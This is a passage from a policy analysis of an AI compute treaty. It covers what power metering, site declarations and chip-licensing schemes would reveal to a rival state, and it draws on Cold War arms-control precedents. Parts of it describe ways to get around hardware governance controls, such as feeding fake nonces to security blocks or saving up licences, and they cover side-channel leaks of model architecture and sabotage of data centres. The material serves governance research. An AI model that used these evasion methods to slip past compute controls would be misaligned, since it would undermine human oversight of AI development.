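The split between training and serving is the clearest thing the authorizing state can infer, because the compliance check itself produces it. If that state can check whether each chip is training, it can add up the results and learn what share of the other side's computing goes into building new models. A shift of 100,000 chips from serving to training would suggest that a large project was starting, perhaps before anyone had announced it. Given the accuracy figures above, chip telemetry could probably support this inference if the readings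 are genuine. A facility meter would give only a rough estimate, since it doesn't measure each job's share of the load.

Outages and restarts should also be fairly easy to see. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) published power traces in *LLM-PowerTrace* from 1,788 fine-tuning runs, which train existing models further, and 405 serving runs. The fine-tuning traces begin with two distinct plateaus while the software starts up, and later show drops at regular intervals as the system saves its progress. In a record that detailed, a crash would probably appear as an unscheduled drop followed by the start-up pattern. This is a fairly safe guess, but Wang and colleagues did not try to detect crashes, and they used only four chips in each of their main fine-tuning runs.

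Keeping half a million chips working together takes skill, so a rival would want to know how reliable a run is. If the illustrative run stopped three times a day and took half an hour to recover each time, it would lose about 6% of its computing. A rival that tracked this figure over several runs would see whether the other side's engineers were improving, or whether a new domestically made chip was failing more often than the imported one it replaced. Frequent saves might also suggest poor reliability, since a developer that expects many crashes has more reason to save often.

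Outages can also expose a site's dependence on the surrounding grid. Wang and colleagues mention that in July 2024, about 1,500 megawatts of data-centre load in Northern Virginia disconnected almost at once after a fault on a single transmission system. A rival with records from several sites could see which ones disconnected together, and might guess that they shared a weak point in the grid.

Iteration time is harder to use. Suppose a fast meter showed that the illustrative run completed an iteration every 10 seconds. At 4×10^20 FLOP per second, that is 4×10^21 FLOP per iteration. If the rival knew that the model had 5 trillion parameters, it could use the 6 × parameters × tokens formula to infer a batch of about 130 million tokens. Batch size is a design choice that laboratories often keep secret. Without the parameter count, the rival would learn only the product of parameter count and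 batch size.

This calculation assumes that each swing in the power record marks one full iteration. No published study has tested the method on a large run. Kimpson and colleagues list model size, batch size, the division of work among chips, the network and the hardware as influences on the rhythm, so the rival cannot determine any one of them from one measurement of it. Changes in the rhythm may be more informative. If it slowed by a fifth halfway through a run at the same site, the rival could rule out most explanations involving different equipment and look for a change in the method or a fault.

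The rival might also learn something about the customers from the records. In the serving traces, Wang and colleagues found that the pattern of incoming requests shaped the power curve more than any other factor. They could predict power from a log of requests with a median correlation of 0.83 in tests that replayed real traffic. The rival would have to do the reverse and infer requests from power, which Wang and colleagues did not attempt. It might still be able to see when a service was busy, how quickly its use was growing from month to month, or whether a site that worked for the defence ministry had a surge in requests during a crisis. The busiest hours would be harder to read, because once a chip reaches its power limit, extra requests lengthen the wait and barely raise the power.

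### Could the records expose the model itself?

Physical signals from a chip can reveal parts of a model's design. Researchers call these signals side channels because they leak information by an unintended route. *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (Maia, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) recovered the architecture of neural networks, meaning the arrangement and size of their layers. *Peering inside the Black-Box* (Xiao, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reported recovering complete architectures. In both studies, the researchers chose their instruments for the attack, whereas a treaty meter would have a fixed position and a limited speed.

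Weights are harder to infer. *Kraken* (Horváth, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) reports that some information about a language model's weights leaks, but this part of the work is exploratory. Detecting a leak also falls far short of copying a model with trillions of parameters.

There is also some evidence that metering can reveal what text a model was trained on. *TranScope* (2026) reports that processor counters could be used to tell whether a piece of text had been in a small model's training set, with over 90% accuracy in most cases, and that power readings differed slightly between texts that had been in the set and texts that had not. The models ran on ordinary processors, not AI chips. The researchers used randomly generated sequences as the comparison texts, so the method may partly have learned to tell real writing from random text. The results are therefore weak evidence that a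 rival could check whether a particular book or military document had gone into a frontier model.

The risk depends heavily on which level of record the state agrees to. I know of no published work that recovers a model's architecture from the combined power of a large data centre, where the signals of many thousands of chips blur together. A probe on a single board is closer to the conditions of the laboratory attacks. Chip telemetry falls between the two. Its memory counter, for example, could give a rough indication of model size, because a model with 5 trillion parameters takes up about 5 terabytes at one byte per parameter. The indication would be only rough because serving software often reserves more memory than the weights need.

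A rival with its own data centres could try to improve on such hints by running thousands of known workloads and cataloguing their traces. Wang and colleagues did something similar for open models and found that the energy used in each fine-tuning step closely follows the amount of computation, which depends on model size, batch size and text length. Their formula also predicted the energy use of settings they had left out when fitting it. But different combinations of settings can use the same amount of energy, so the rival would have to guess which one the other side was using. The number of chips and total compute in the licence request would narrow the choice. A state might therefore want to make its metering records less detailed before handing them over, and to consider what more a network tap at the same site would reveal.

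## What would declared sites add to what satellites and public records show?

An agreement would probably begin with a list of sites, because the authorizing state has to know where the chips are before anyone can attach a meter or a network tap. For each data centre, the developing state might declare the address, the operator, the power capacity, and the type and number of chips. Handing over the list would expose the developing state only to the extent that the entries are new to its rival.

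A rival would learn almost nothing from the address of a very large site, because the equipment that powers and cools half a million chips is visible from orbit. It could learn much more from other entries on the list, and even the address of a small site could be new to it.

### What outsiders can already see

In arms control, "national technical means" are a state's own satellites, sensors and signals intelligence, which it can use without the other side's cooperation. For AI, Wasil and colleagues extend the term to whistleblowers, customs data, energy monitoring and the tracking of large payments.

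Governments publish little about what they know of each other's data centres. The best public substitute is probably Epoch AI's database, which relies on commercial satellite images and public documents. An intelligence service can presumably learn more. Estimates based on public knowledge are therefore likely to overstate how much declaring a site would add to what a rival already knows.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling units around the building or on its roof, a row of backup generators alongside it, and an electrical substation nearby.

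Permits give details that satellite images don't show. An American data centre normally needs an air-quality permit for its diesel generators. The application gives their number and capacity, and often the data centre's owner, address and blueprints. Companies reveal more in investor calls, annual reports and social media posts.

Chip sales provide a separate check. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Knowing who owns the chips limits how many could be somewhere unexpected, though it doesn't show where they are.

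### From cooling fans to FLOP at one site

Analysts can estimate a data center's power capacity from satellite images. At the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, which OpenAI uses, the images show rows of chillers with 24 fans each. Epoch AI estimates the cooling capacity of one chiller from its fans and multiplies by the number of chillers. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so cooling capacity indicates power capacity.

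Epoch AI compared six estimates of the power capacity, including cooling, of each of the eight buildings at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI settled on 147. Its *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts the computing equipment alone at 103 megawatts per building, or 824 megawatts for all eight.

The rest is arithmetic:

- Chips: Epoch AI thinks the first building holds about 50,000 Nvidia chips, which works out at roughly 2 kilowatts each once servers and networking are included. Eight similar buildings would hold about 400,000.
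- Speed: at peak, the campus could perform about 2×10^21 operations per second with 8-bit numbers, as much as a million H100s.
- Compute: over 90 days at 40% utilisation, that comes to about 6.3×10^27 FLOP, or twice the illustrative run. Even at 100% utilisation, the campus could not exceed 1.6×10^28.

Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For a site like Abilene, that means a range of 590 to 1,150 megawatts. If utilisation could also be anywhere from 30% to 50%, the 90-day total could range from 3.4×10^27 to 1.1×10^28 FLOP. Abilene's power figure is firmer than that because Oracle, which owns the chips, said on a September 2026 earnings call that it had delivered six of the eight buildings with 618 megawatts between them, exactly 103 each.

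As with Colossus 2, outsiders can't tell how much of this capacity goes to any one run. Epoch AI estimates that average power use across the sites in its database is 60–80% of capacity.

Outsiders can also date new capacity fairly well. Epoch AI judged that the first building was fully running by about 26 September 2025, partly because cars were neatly parked beside it while construction trucks still surrounded the second. It assumed the last two buildings would take as long to finish as the third had. The rival could use such evidence to estimate when the chips became available, but not when a training run started.

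### Where the public picture runs out

As of 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Most of the rest is probably not secret, because Epoch AI concentrates on large sites and the many smaller ones could add up to a lot of capacity.

Some large sites are also hard to assess from satellite images. Amazon's standard data centres can hold tens of thousands of AI chips with no obvious cooling equipment outside. When Epoch AI misidentified the type of cooling at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, its model produced an unrealistic estimate of 1.5 gigawatts for one building.

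Satellites are much less useful for finding data centres below about 10 megawatts, which is enough power for roughly 10,000 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten write that a 10-megawatt data centre needs large cooling towers or chillers that look odd on a building of about 2,000 square metres. A data centre a tenth that size can use the same kind of chiller as a hospital or hotel, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single open-source analysis, in which an image classifier found every data centre above that size and missed all four below it.

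Identifying a building as a data centre doesn't show what is inside it. Scher and Thiergart think satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from other kinds.

A state that tried to hide a site could probably build a larger one. Koopmanschap and Barten think it would be difficult to conceal 100,000 H100s, but they can't rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026), Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser consider the seabed an unlikely hiding place, mainly because large training runs need constant hands-on repairs. They cite a Meta run on 16,384 chips that had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. They think a state would be more likely to build underground or disguise the site as an industrial plant.

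### What the list would add

A declared figure can be more useful than an equally accurate outside estimate because a state that signs a false declaration has broken the agreement, whereas an error in Epoch AI's estimate for Abilene would not be a violation. If states must declare every site, hiding one also becomes riskier, since the rival would only have to find it to prove a violation.

The rival could also use the declared figures to improve its estimates of undeclared sites. Epoch AI has been able to check its cooling model against a known capacity in only two cases. A government with exact chip counts for a hundred sites, and its own images of each, could correct its methods and then apply them to buildings it suspected. This may be one of the more valuable things a declaration reveals, and the declaring state could easily overlook it.

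For small or disguised sites, almost everything on the list would be new to the rival. The number of such sites declared depends on the agreement's size limit. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres of all kinds worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Lowering the limit from 10 megawatts to 0.1 would make the list of sites at least seven times as long, and satellites can't pick out most of the sites it would add.

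At large sites, the rival would learn most from a declaration's entries about who uses the chips. Epoch AI says that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may not reveal who uses it or how much of it each user has, because AI companies often keep their rental deals secret. The illustrative run would need about four of Abilene's eight buildings. Commercial satellite images taken during the run would probably not show which ones, but a declaration that assigned runs to buildings would.

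Military and intelligence work is harder still to see from outside, because a bank and a defence ministry can use the same chips and cooling units. A state might expose such work even without declaring it. If it opened seven buildings to inspectors but asked them to stay out of an eighth, the rival would have good reason to suspect that the work was done there.

### What a rival could do with the knowledge

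Data centres became military targets in the 2026 war with Iran. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates on 1 March. Debris from another strike damaged a third in Bahrain.

*AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that six months after the strikes, AWS gave up on restoring data held only in one of its three UAE zones, and that its Bahrain region was effectively offline. Iran claimed further strikes in April, but bne IntelliNews said the claim could not be independently verified. In July, Iran claimed to have hit Amazon's main Bahrain site with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026).

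Iran found its targets without a treaty declaration. *'Enemy technology infrastructure'* (Desmarais, 2026) describes a list of about 30 American technology sites in the region that an Iranian news agency published in March. *Iran's Stargate Threat* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) recounts that in April a Revolutionary Guards general released a video threatening OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi. The video used satellite imagery of the site, with the caption "Nothing stays hidden to our sight, though hidden by Google."

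But Iran probably lacked the information that would have mattered most to a military planner. RUSI thinks it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether the data centres it struck on 1 March were doing military work, since cloud companies don't publish lists of their clients or say where each client's work runs. The Revolutionary Guards said the attacks were meant to identify the sites' military role. If the sites' military users had been declared, Iran would have had that information before it struck.

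Better information might not have made the attacks worse. RUSI suggests that Iran also wanted to harm Gulf states and disrupt daily life, and attacking almost any American data centre would have done that. A credible declaration that a site did only civilian work might give it some protection, because the laws of war forbid attacks on civilian objects and armies struggle to tell which data centres are civilian.

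Sabotage requires less force than a missile strike. Brookings, a think tank in Washington, points out that disabling the cooling systems, transformers or generators can take a large cluster offline. The rival may already know from satellite images where a transformer is. It would learn from the declaration which transformer feeds an important run, and it could combine that with the dates in the licence request to choose when to act.

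Teague and colleagues note that some proposals for deterring dangerous AI projects rely on the same knowledge, because each side must be able to locate the other's computing power. Exposure is part of the purpose of these schemes, but that is unlikely to reassure a government whose own site is exposed.

Naming a site's operator in a declaration would help a rival recruit informants, as naming it in a licence request would. With a declared site, the targets would include the technicians, guards and network engineers who have access to the equipment. The rival would gain little at Abilene, where the companies involved are already publicly known, and much more at a site with no known connection to AI.

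A rival could also tamper with equipment before it reaches the building. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, warns that attackers could insert backdoors into cables, cooling or power systems, and that parts made in China are especially risky. The attacker has to know which order is going where, so a list of planned expansions would be more useful than a list of finished buildings.

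### Would states accept such a list?

Most governments have accepted a similar arrangement for nuclear energy, in which foreigners know where their reactors are. Nearly all states without nuclear weapons have agreed to declare their nuclear material and facilities to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check the declarations. Wasil and colleagues note that the agency also compares them with satellite images.

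The comparison with nuclear declarations is weaker for the United States and China, the two countries that matter most here. As recognised nuclear-weapon states, they may choose which civilian facilities to offer for inspection, and they don't have to declare their weapons sites. Nuclear declarations also go to an international agency, whereas an AI site list might go straight to a rival.

AI work is also easier to divide up and hide than a nuclear power station. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says governments should be able to locate large data centres within days or weeks, but calls it a significant challenge to show that a country has no secret project using undeclared chips. The draft would require countries to report every cluster larger than 16 H100s.

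A limit that low would greatly widen the search. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) estimates that about 235,000 sites in the United States could host a 16-chip cluster. If 130 of them secretly did, fewer than 3,000 random inspections a year would have a 95% chance of finding at least one, but nearly all of those inspections would be at factories, offices and other sites with no hidden chips.

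A state that has hidden nothing gives up little by declaring sites that satellites have already found, but a state that has kept a site secret must either reveal everything about it at once or break the agreement on the first day.

### The United States and China start from different places

Far more is public about American data centres than about Chinese ones. Of the 86 sites in Globaia's *The Build-out*, which displays Epoch AI's data, three are Chinese. *The Build-out* attributes the gap to what open sources can confirm, not to where countries are building. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes one of the Chinese sites, in Inner Mongolia, with noticeably less evidence than there is for Abilene.

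| | Stargate Abilene | Huawei Horinger |
|---|---|---|
| Power for computing equipment | 824 MW | 170 MW |
| Computing capacity, in H100s | 1,019,000 | 81,000 |
| Official documents | Air permit application with blueprints, state building filings | A local government notice that one building was complete |
| Signs that a building is running | Company announcements, parked cars | Blurred fans and water vapour in satellite images, parked cars |
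| User | OpenAI | Not identified |

A one-line declaration of chip type would also prevent errors in estimating a site's computing capacity from its power. Based on the table's figures, a megawatt supports about 1,240 H100s' worth of computing at Abilene but only about 480 at Horinger, which uses Huawei chips. An analyst who correctly measured Horinger's power but assumed it used Abilene's chips would overestimate its computing capacity by a factor of 2.6.

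Some information about Chinese data centres is already public. TechNode (2026) reported in September, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese developer DeepSeek planned to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. TechNode named the chip model and reported that DeepSeek intended to use the chips to serve users and had no current plans to use them for training. These details cover much of what a state would have to declare about a site, although they describe a plan and could turn out to be wrong.

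National totals are less certain because Chinese firms can smuggle chips or rent them remotely. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington can't know how China uses its computing power without identity checks on buyers and cloud customers. ChinaTalk hopes that the US government keeps a credible secret estimate. If it does, declaring sites would reveal less than the public record suggests, but Beijing can't be sure of that and will probably plan as if the list would give Washington new information.

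Public evidence suggests that if the two countries exchanged lists of sites, China would reveal more about location and scale, while the United States would reveal more about who uses which building, since so much of the rest is already public. The US government may not know all the users. Lawfare reports that data-centre landlords rarely advertise who their other tenants are, and that a 2024 proposal to make American cloud companies verify their customers is effectively dead. The government might therefore have to collect tenants' names before it could declare them. China could reasonably object that the addresses it received in return were already on the internet.

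## How does the form of approval change what is exposed?

The information a licence request exposes depends on what the rival approves. The rival might decide on each training run, set a yearly allowance, or agree once to a rule that the chips then enforce. Approval on paper takes only a few messages, but chips that enforce it need messages regularly, and even a request made of random numbers can be informative.

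### Chips that stop without a licence

In CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a Washington think tank proposed "operating licenses" for AI chips. A security module would let the chip work only while it held a key that the manufacturer or a regulator renewed from time to time. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, worked out a simple version called offline licensing:

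1. The owner sends the regulator the ID numbers of its chips, by email or through a web portal.
2. The regulator returns a small signed file for each chip. The file holds the chip's ID, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work.
3. The chip checks the signature, the ID and whether the licence is new.
4. The chip counts down the allowance as it runs. At zero it stops until it has another licence.

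Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 clock cycles. A chip running at an assumed 2 billion cycles per second would use these up in just under six days. The illustrative run would need 16 such licences for each chip, or about 8 million in all, though software could handle most of them.

The request needs to include only the chip IDs, and Petrie leaves the purpose and location optional. But a list of 500,000 IDs reveals the number of chips, and the date of the request suggests when the run will start. The licences would reveal little about utilisation, because a chip's clock ticks at about the same rate however well the developer uses the chip.

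Petrie designed the system for American export controls, with one government in charge. Under mutual approval, both governments would sign each licence, so both would see the IDs. Washington could probably match the IDs of American-made chips to sales records and find out which ones had reached China through smugglers. Beijing would have fewer records of its own to compare with an American list.

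Two details of the design would reveal more. A chip loses its unused allowance when it loses power, so a large outage would probably cause a wave of early requests. Petrie worries that owners could save up licences and keep running their chips after approvals stop. Petrie therefore suggests that regulators demand proof that a chip has used its old licences before they issue more, and this proof would amount to a metering record.

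*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that smaller allowances mean more frequent renewals. The size of the allowance therefore affects both control and exposure. With six-day licences, the rival could stop the illustrative run within a week, but it would also receive renewal requests from the chips about every six days. A single 90-day licence would reveal little after the start date, but the rival could not stop the run once it had begun.

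### Thousands of checks in one chip

An attacker who defeats a chip's only licensing mechanism can use the chip freely. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes spreading thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across each chip. Each block performs an essential task, such as routing data, and stops if it has no current authorization. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of an H100's transistors.

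To get a licence, a block generates a random number called a nonce, and the chip's owner passes it to the authorizer. The authorizer signs a licence that works only for that nonce. The block checks the signature and adds to its allowance. If each chip had 1,000 blocks and each block needed two licences a day, the illustrative run would send out a billion nonces a day.

A random number contains no information about the workload or the chip's identity. The volume of requests would still indicate how many chips were switched on. The requests might also show restarts, because a block's allowance returns to zero whenever the chip powers on.

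The developing state could hide some of this by mixing in fake nonces. In the main design, the blocks hold no secret key, so they cannot prove that a nonce is genuine. Licences for fake nonces would unlock nothing, and the rival could not tell how many of these it had signed. Petrie does not discuss this tactic, which is an inference from the design, and it would be less attractive if every licence counted against a quota. One variant would expose more because it replaces the random number with the block's permanent ID and a running count of its licences, which could let the rival follow individual chips for years.

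It is unclear whether the blocks would hold up under mutual approval. Petrie mainly considers attacks by a secret private project with about $1 billion, and resisting a state that physically possesses the chips is the more ambitious goal.

### Rules that both governments sign

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, could remove the need for a request. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that can read everything going in and out. This processor could enforce a rule, such as a limit on the FLOP used in any one run. Governments could change the rule later only if enough of the agreed parties signed the update.

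With flexHEGs, the essential messages go to the chip. The authorizing state helps to sign a new set of rules, perhaps every three months, and the chip stops if its current set expires. The *Interim Report* by Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) says that enforcing rules on the chip removes the need to send verification information to regulators. Licences could arrive through a data diode, a link that carries data in only one direction. Security blocks would also need an outgoing link, because they have to send out a nonce first.

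If the two governments agreed on a limit of 5×10^27 FLOP, the illustrative run could start without any request, but the rival would have approved only the general limit. To give the rival a say over each run, the governments could make the chips require a signature for that specific run, which Petrie and colleagues also list as an option. The state training the AI could identify the run by a commitment, a cryptographic fingerprint that does not reveal the code. The rival would then not know what it was signing unless the chips could also attest to what the code did.

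A flexHEG creates a different danger because it puts a device that can read all of a chip's traffic inside the other side's data centres. A hidden flaw in the device could expose far more than a licence request would. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) requires that the device contain no backdoors for secret surveillance or control.

Expiring rules also give each government a way to shut down the other's chips. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, warn that a state could refuse to sign the next update, which would be especially dangerous if it had secretly freed its own chips from the rules. They consider letting a majority of the signatories extend the old rules, but this wouldn't help with only two signatories, because a majority would require both. Letting either government extend the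 rules alone would prevent such a shutdown, but then neither could count on the old rules expiring.

All these designs need more development. Ansari judges that today's commercial attestation still falls well short of a version that could resist a state with physical access to the chips, though the gap is narrowing. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) includes shared control among the measures for a proposed treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, whose members would promise not to use advanced chips for excessively risky training runs.

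### Five forms of approval

The table shows what the authorizing state would learn under each of five forms of approval if the developing state planned the illustrative run. No such agreement exists, so the entries are inferred from the run's figures. They leave out metering records and site inspections, which could supply some of the missing information.

| Form of approval | What the rival receives | What it still has to guess | What it can base a veto on |
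|---|---|---|---|
| A licence for each run, with reasons | 3.1×10^27 FLOP, 500,000 chips, a start on 1 March 2027, the purpose, perhaps the code and data | How capable the model will be | Size, timing, purpose and precautions |
| A licence for each run above a threshold, without reasons | 3.1×10^27 FLOP, 500,000 chips, a start on 1 March 2027 | Purpose, data and model design | Size and timing |
| A standing quota | An allowance of, say, 1.5 billion chip-hours a year for training | Whether a run this large is happening, and when | Nothing about this run; it can only dispute the next quota |
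| Approval by default unless vetoed | A notice, say 30 days ahead, with the total and the start date | Number of chips, purpose, data and model design | Size and timing, with little time for questions |
| A joint secretariat that passes on only a verdict | The word "approved" and the date of the verdict | Almost everything except that a large run is coming | The judgement of the secretariat's staff |

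*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* contains the fullest published version of a licence with reasons. Before any run above 10^22 FLOP, a state would have to give a joint technical body access to all the training code and data, along with an estimate of the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and either could demand changes. They couldn't remove data or storage devices, but an expert who has read the code may remember its best ideas.

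The draft bans runs above 10^24 FLOP, so it would never license the illustrative run, which is about 3,000 times that limit. The inspectors would see the code for much smaller models, though some of its methods might still work at a larger scale.

A quota hides a run's timing well but gives the rival little control over it. The illustrative run would use 1.1 billion of the quota's 1.5 billion chip-hours, and the state could extend it from 90 days to 125 without asking anyone. Much of the exposure would probably come earlier, when each government had to justify the quota it wanted. A quota on training alone would also require chips that can distinguish training from other work. Petrie's clock-cycle licences don't do this, so a quota based on them would have to cover serving users too.

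The exposure also depends on how the rival hands out the quota. If the rival released 125 million chip-hours a month, the illustrative run would use almost nine months' worth, so the state would have to save up licences. But a rule against saving licences would prevent that, and the proof of use would show the rival when the chips were busy. Releasing the whole year's quota at once would avoid both problems, but the rival could then not stop a run until the following year.

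Approval by default is hard to build into a chip. Petrie and colleagues point out that an owner can block any "stop" signal, so the only reliable off-switch is a licence that expires. To approve runs by default, the rival would have to issue licences automatically and veto a run by withholding the next one. MIRI's draft treaty would allow a "presumption of approval" for some activities, such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. A state that used this exception would reveal the run's field, which a notice that only announced the run would not.

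A secretariat could keep almost everything from the rival government if its staff kept quiet and its computers were secure. It could also obscure a run's start date by announcing its verdicts once a quarter. But holding both countries' plans would make it an obvious target for spies. Petrie and colleagues think it would be extremely difficult to find or create a body that all the major powers would trust, which is one of their arguments for using chips instead. The technical body in MIRI's draft would instead share information about declared runs with both governments, to help them do their own checks.

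### What a veto adds to monitoring

Monitoring lets a rival watch what a state does, while a veto also lets the rival interfere and see how the state reacts. There seems to be no published analysis of training-run approval as a way of gathering intelligence, so the examples here are based on reasoning about incentives.

Delay is probably the easiest way for the rival to probe the developing state. At $2 per chip-hour, half a million idle chips cost $24 million a day, or about $500 million over three weeks. If the rival withheld its answer for that long, it could see whether the developing state waited, moved the chips to other work or had its president complain. A government that offered concessions after two days would look desperate, while one that quietly accepted the $500 million loss might not care much about the date.

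The rival could use questions to get details that the form leaves out. If it asks why the run needs 500,000 chips and not 400,000, an honest answer might reveal the expected utilisation or how often the chips fail. Refusing to answer could put the run at risk under MIRI's draft, which lets the technical body request any additional documentation and deny a run if its staff don't get enough access to the data.

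A refusal could show how small a run the developing state would accept. Suppose the rival turns down 3.1×10^27 FLOP, and the state then proposes 2.5×10^27 and later 2×10^27. If the rival refuses those too and the state drops the project, the rival might infer that the state didn't think a much smaller run was worth doing.

The developing state could bluff, respond to every delay in the same way, and never submit a smaller version of a run. The treaty could help by setting a deadline, limiting the questions the rival can ask, and treating silence as consent. The threat of retaliation would also provide some protection, since the rival needs approval for its own runs, but it would provide less if the rival has few large runs planned.

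The rival might also demand something in return for approval. Aarne and Petrie expect states to use a veto rarely, but they think it would give a lagging state leverage to make the leader slow down or share technology. The simplest veto they describe would let each bloc disable much of the other's computing power, which would require no information about any particular run. A veto limited to runs that advance the frontier would be less drastic, but the rival would have to know which runs those were.

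### What the rival gives away

The authorizing state also reveals information through its decisions. Suppose Washington approves a Chinese language model on 500,000 chips within a week, but spends two months on a protein-design model that needs only 20,000. Beijing would then have a fairly good idea of what worries Washington. If Washington asked about one unusual training method, Beijing might suspect that American laboratories used it too, or that someone had leaked the Chinese plans.

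Refusing a run because of secret intelligence would be especially risky. If nothing in the request explained the refusal, the developing state might start looking for a spy. The authorizing state might therefore approve a run it would rather stop, or refuse a few harmless runs to disguise the pattern. It could also refuse without giving reasons, but the developing state would then find it harder to tell a genuine safety objection from harassment.

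### The cost of telling the rival less

If a request gives only the size and date of a training run, the rival may be unable to tell a customer service model from one for designing weapons. It can approve both, refuse both or ask for more information. If it is nervous enough to refuse both, the state seeking approval may end up volunteering the details that the short request was supposed to protect.

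How much this matters depends on what the agreement is for. If the two governments only want to keep runs below a certain size, they need to know little besides the size. If they are worried about particular methods or uses, a veto without reasons would often miss the dangerous runs.

Detailed reasons could also work against an agreement meant to slow AI development. O'Gara and colleagues warn that leaks from verification could speed up a race, because developers might learn about competitors' breakthroughs and use them. The governments could ask for reasons only above a second, higher threshold, but those runs would probably use the methods a rival most wanted to copy.

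## What have rival states exposed to each other under arms control?

At first, the United States and the Soviet Union argued over whether to let in a few inspectors. Within three decades, they had agreed to exchange missile serial numbers, flight-test recordings and the locations of nuclear bases. Their treaties give some idea of what a state will show a rival and what it will insist on hiding.

### Three inspections or seven

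From 1958, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union negotiated over a permanent ban on nuclear tests. Underground tests were the main difficulty because, as Daley explains, seismologists could not always tell an explosion from an earthquake. The United States wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors, but the Soviet Union worried about what else they would see there.

The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, a digest of American diplomatic records, says Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev often maintained that three inspections a year were enough and that more would be "tantamount to spying". According to a chronology in *Time*, the United States suggested 20 inspections in August 1960 and the Soviets countered with three, but in November 1961 they withdrew that offer, saying the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies".

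In December 1962 Khrushchev told President Kennedy that he accepted an American offer of two to four on-site inspections a year under a nuclear test ban. The American negotiator, Arthur Dean, insisted that he had said eight to ten, in informal talks without an interpreter. By February 1963 Washington had come down to seven. Daley points out that both sides' numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept, not technical findings.

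American and Soviet scientists had suggested using automatic seismic stations, or "black boxes", which would reveal less than visits by inspectors. Khrushchev liked the idea. Kennedy's science adviser warned that the stations couldn't replace inspections because so little was known about earthquakes in the Soviet Union. Instruments in data centres would pose a similar problem, since the rival can't recognise a suspicious reading without knowing what normal readings look like.

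On 15 July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew his offer altogether, according to a telegram from the American envoy Averell Harriman in the State Department's *338. Editorial Note*. The three governments then agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* notes that leaving out underground tests removed the need for the inspections that worried the Kremlin. But according to the National Security Archive, the treaty made underground testing routine and so helped both sides develop new weapons.

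Fear of spying may not have been Moscow's real reason, since a government that simply wanted to keep testing could have used the same excuse. Either way, the two sides narrowed the treaty to what each could check from outside the other's territory. An AI agreement could be narrowed in a similar way, to cover only training runs that need a campus large enough for satellites to see.

In 1974 the two superpowers agreed to limit underground nuclear tests instead of banning them. The Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* recounts that the Threshold Test Ban Treaty capped the explosive yield of each test at 150 kilotons. This cap is probably the closest nuclear equivalent of a compute threshold, because it limits the size of an event rather than the number of weapons. Before ratifying the treaty, the two countries had to agree on how to verify it. The Center for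 Arms Control and Non-Proliferation describes joint experiments in which experts from each side assessed the other's methods of measuring yield.

### A factory that made both legal and banned missiles

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 was the first to open many sites on American and Soviet territory to inspection. It banned the SS-20, a two-stage Soviet missile, but allowed the longer-range SS-25, which had three stages. The factory at Votkinsk, near the Urals, had assembled both. Up to 30 American inspectors lived at its gate and checked what came out, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Magna, Utah.

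Missiles left Votkinsk in canisters inside railcars. The Americans brought an X-ray machine called CargoScan to tell the two types of missile apart without unpacking them. According to an official history hosted online by the Federation of American Scientists, the machine measured the length and diameter of the missile's second stage.

An X-ray could reveal more than that, so the two governments limited what it could show. Their December 1989 agreement, available from FAS as *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions*, allowed an image covering the 307-centimetre cylindrical part of the SS-25's second stage, plus 25 centimetres at one end and 7 at the other. The image could show only the top and bottom edges of the missile and had to leave out a band 139 centimetres wide along the middle.

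The Soviets did not have to take the inspectors' word for any of this:

1. Soviet staff marked on the railcar where the beam should start and stop, and they could shield the parts of the missile that were off limits.
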